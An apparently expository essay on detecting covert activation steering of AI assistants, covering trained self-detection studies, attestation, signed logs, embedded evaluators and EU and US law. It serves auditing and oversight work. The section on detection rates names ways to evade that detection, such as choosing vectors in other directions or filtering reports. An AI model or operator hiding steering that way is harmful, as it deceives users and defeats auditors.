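A model computes with its own activations, so it might detect when somebody alters them. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected the concept only about 20 percent of the time, even at the most favorable layer and strength. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later repeated the test on open-weight models and found internal signs of detection that the final layers suppressed.

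Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tried to train seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts by comparing a prompt such as "Tell me about London" with prompts about household objects. During training, they added a vector about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, and the model learned to report it and name the concept. Other training examples contained random noise, a misleading question or no vector.

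Before training, the models detected between 0 and 8.1 percent of vectors for 121 new concepts. After training, the best one, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, detected 95.5 percent and named the concept in 71.2 percent of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 percent. None of the seven trained models reported a vector when none was present.

These rates determine how much evidence a model's denial provides. Suppose you think a model has an even chance of being steered. If it notices 8 percent of vectors and never raises a false alarm, its "no" lowers that chance only to 48 percent. With a detection rate of 95.5 percent, the same answer lowers it to about 4 percent. Asking an ordinary chatbot whether someone is steering it is therefore nearly useless.

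Even the trained models detected only certain vectors. When the researchers computed vectors of equal length by other methods, a Gemma model detected about 90 percent of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, but only 1 to 9 percent of those that pointed elsewhere. A company that wanted to avoid detection could choose a method that produces vectors in other directions. A vector for a political slant or for favoring a company may also point elsewhere, since the training vectors represented topics. The main tests added each vector at a single token, whereas a company would probably steer at every token.

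Noticing a vector didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 percent. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the answer the vector pushed them toward.

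The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13 percent. Reducing the LoRA add-on to 90 percent of its strength preserved detection but raised the score to only 33.2 percent. After training, the Qwen model that detected steering best complied with 23 percent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 percent.

The main obstacle to using self-detection against covert influence is that the company being audited controls the training. A company that hides a steering vector has no reason to teach its model to report it, and could filter out any report. Self-detection would be more useful to a customer who trains an open-weight model and then pays someone else to run it.

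### Proving what ran

If answers can't identify the cause, somebody has to look at the system that produced them. Attestation lets a computer prove which software it is running. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A protected part of the processor takes the fingerprints of what the machine has loaded and signs them with a secret key. Camargo proposes a signature of this form:

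R = Sign(H(weights), H(policy), H(sampler), H(code), time)

H is the hash. The policy includes any activation steering and any score adjustment, and the sampler is the procedure for picking the next token. Steering doesn't change the hash of the weights, so the hashes of the policy and the code are the important ones here.

The signature in this proposal covers the serving code but not the system prompt or the documents the assistant retrieves. Camargo lists both in a separate proposal for a deployment manifest, but that manifest leaves out the serving code, so an auditor would want the two lists combined. The signature also applies to a time rather than to a particular answer, so users would need further assurance that their own request went to the machine that signed.

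A fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are acceptable. Someone still has to read the code and find out what each vector does, because, as earlier sections showed, a vector's label doesn't settle that. Camargo makes the same point about policies in general, noting that a company could correctly attest that it runs a particular policy even if that policy is slanted.

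Some researchers have worked on proofs that check the computation itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention a system that takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a chatbot. A faster alternative exists, but, like attestation, it requires the provider's cooperation.

Camargo also wants companies to record every change to their runtime policies in a signed log that nobody can quietly rewrite. Such a log would complement the monitoring described above. Together AI's changelog, for example, showed that one unexplained shift was an ordinary change of model. If a monitor detected a shift on a day when the log had no entry, investigators would know to start with that shift. The log would not help detect steering present from the first day unless it also recorded the starting configuration.

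### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

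Access of this kind could solve the attribution problem, because an evaluator who can read the serving code doesn't have to guess from the model's answers. But the access would have to include the software that serves ordinary customers, both for METR's staff at Anthropic and in the scope agreed with OpenAI's assessors. Access to the weights, training records and a test version of the model would not be enough. The evaluators would also have to check more than once, since an engineer can add a vector after they finish.

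### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Its first ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behavior, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

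The ban applies however a company produces the behavior, so it covers a steering vector as much as a trained slant. The difficulty is meeting the threshold of harm. An assistant that steers retired people into ruinous investments could meet it, but one that makes millions of answers slightly more favorable to a party or a phone brand probably wouldn't, because the effect on each person is small and hard to prove. Camargo points out that such small effects can add up to a large one across a population, and the article doesn't obviously address this.

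Advertising rules have a lower threshold but cover less. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides call for clear and conspicuous disclosure of a connection between an endorser and a seller when it could affect the endorsement's credibility and the audience wouldn't expect it. The guides explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive business practices. If a manufacturer paid for a vector that made an assistant recommend its products, the company would have good reason to think it had to disclose this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and name the advertiser and whoever paid. It defines a platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, which doesn't clearly describe a private conversation with an assistant.

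Neither set of advertising rules addresses a slant that nobody paid for. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) argue for disclosure of paid advertising, competition law for a company's promotion of its own products, and better security against outsiders who manipulate a model without the company's help. A political slant that serves the company's owner fits none of these categories.

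Labels also work less well when the influence lies in emphasis. A sponsored link has a place for the word "advertisement", but an answer that dwells on the advantages of electric cars doesn't, even if a manufacturer paid for it to do so. Nor can we rely on users to notice. Qiu and Mei cite a study in which 49 percent of participants failed to detect advertisements in a chatbot's answers, even though the advertisements named specific products.

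According to Qiu and Mei, the main companies' public position in May 2026 was that they kept advertising separate from answers. OpenAI said that ads did not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic said that Claude would have no ads. Regulators can hold companies to such statements, since a company that secretly steered its answers for a sponsor would be breaking its own promise. Srivastav and colleagues argue that bans on manipulative AI are hard to enforce because current methods can't reliably detect the manipulation. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders, but a regulator with the power to demand the serving code and its history could look for the steering vector directly.
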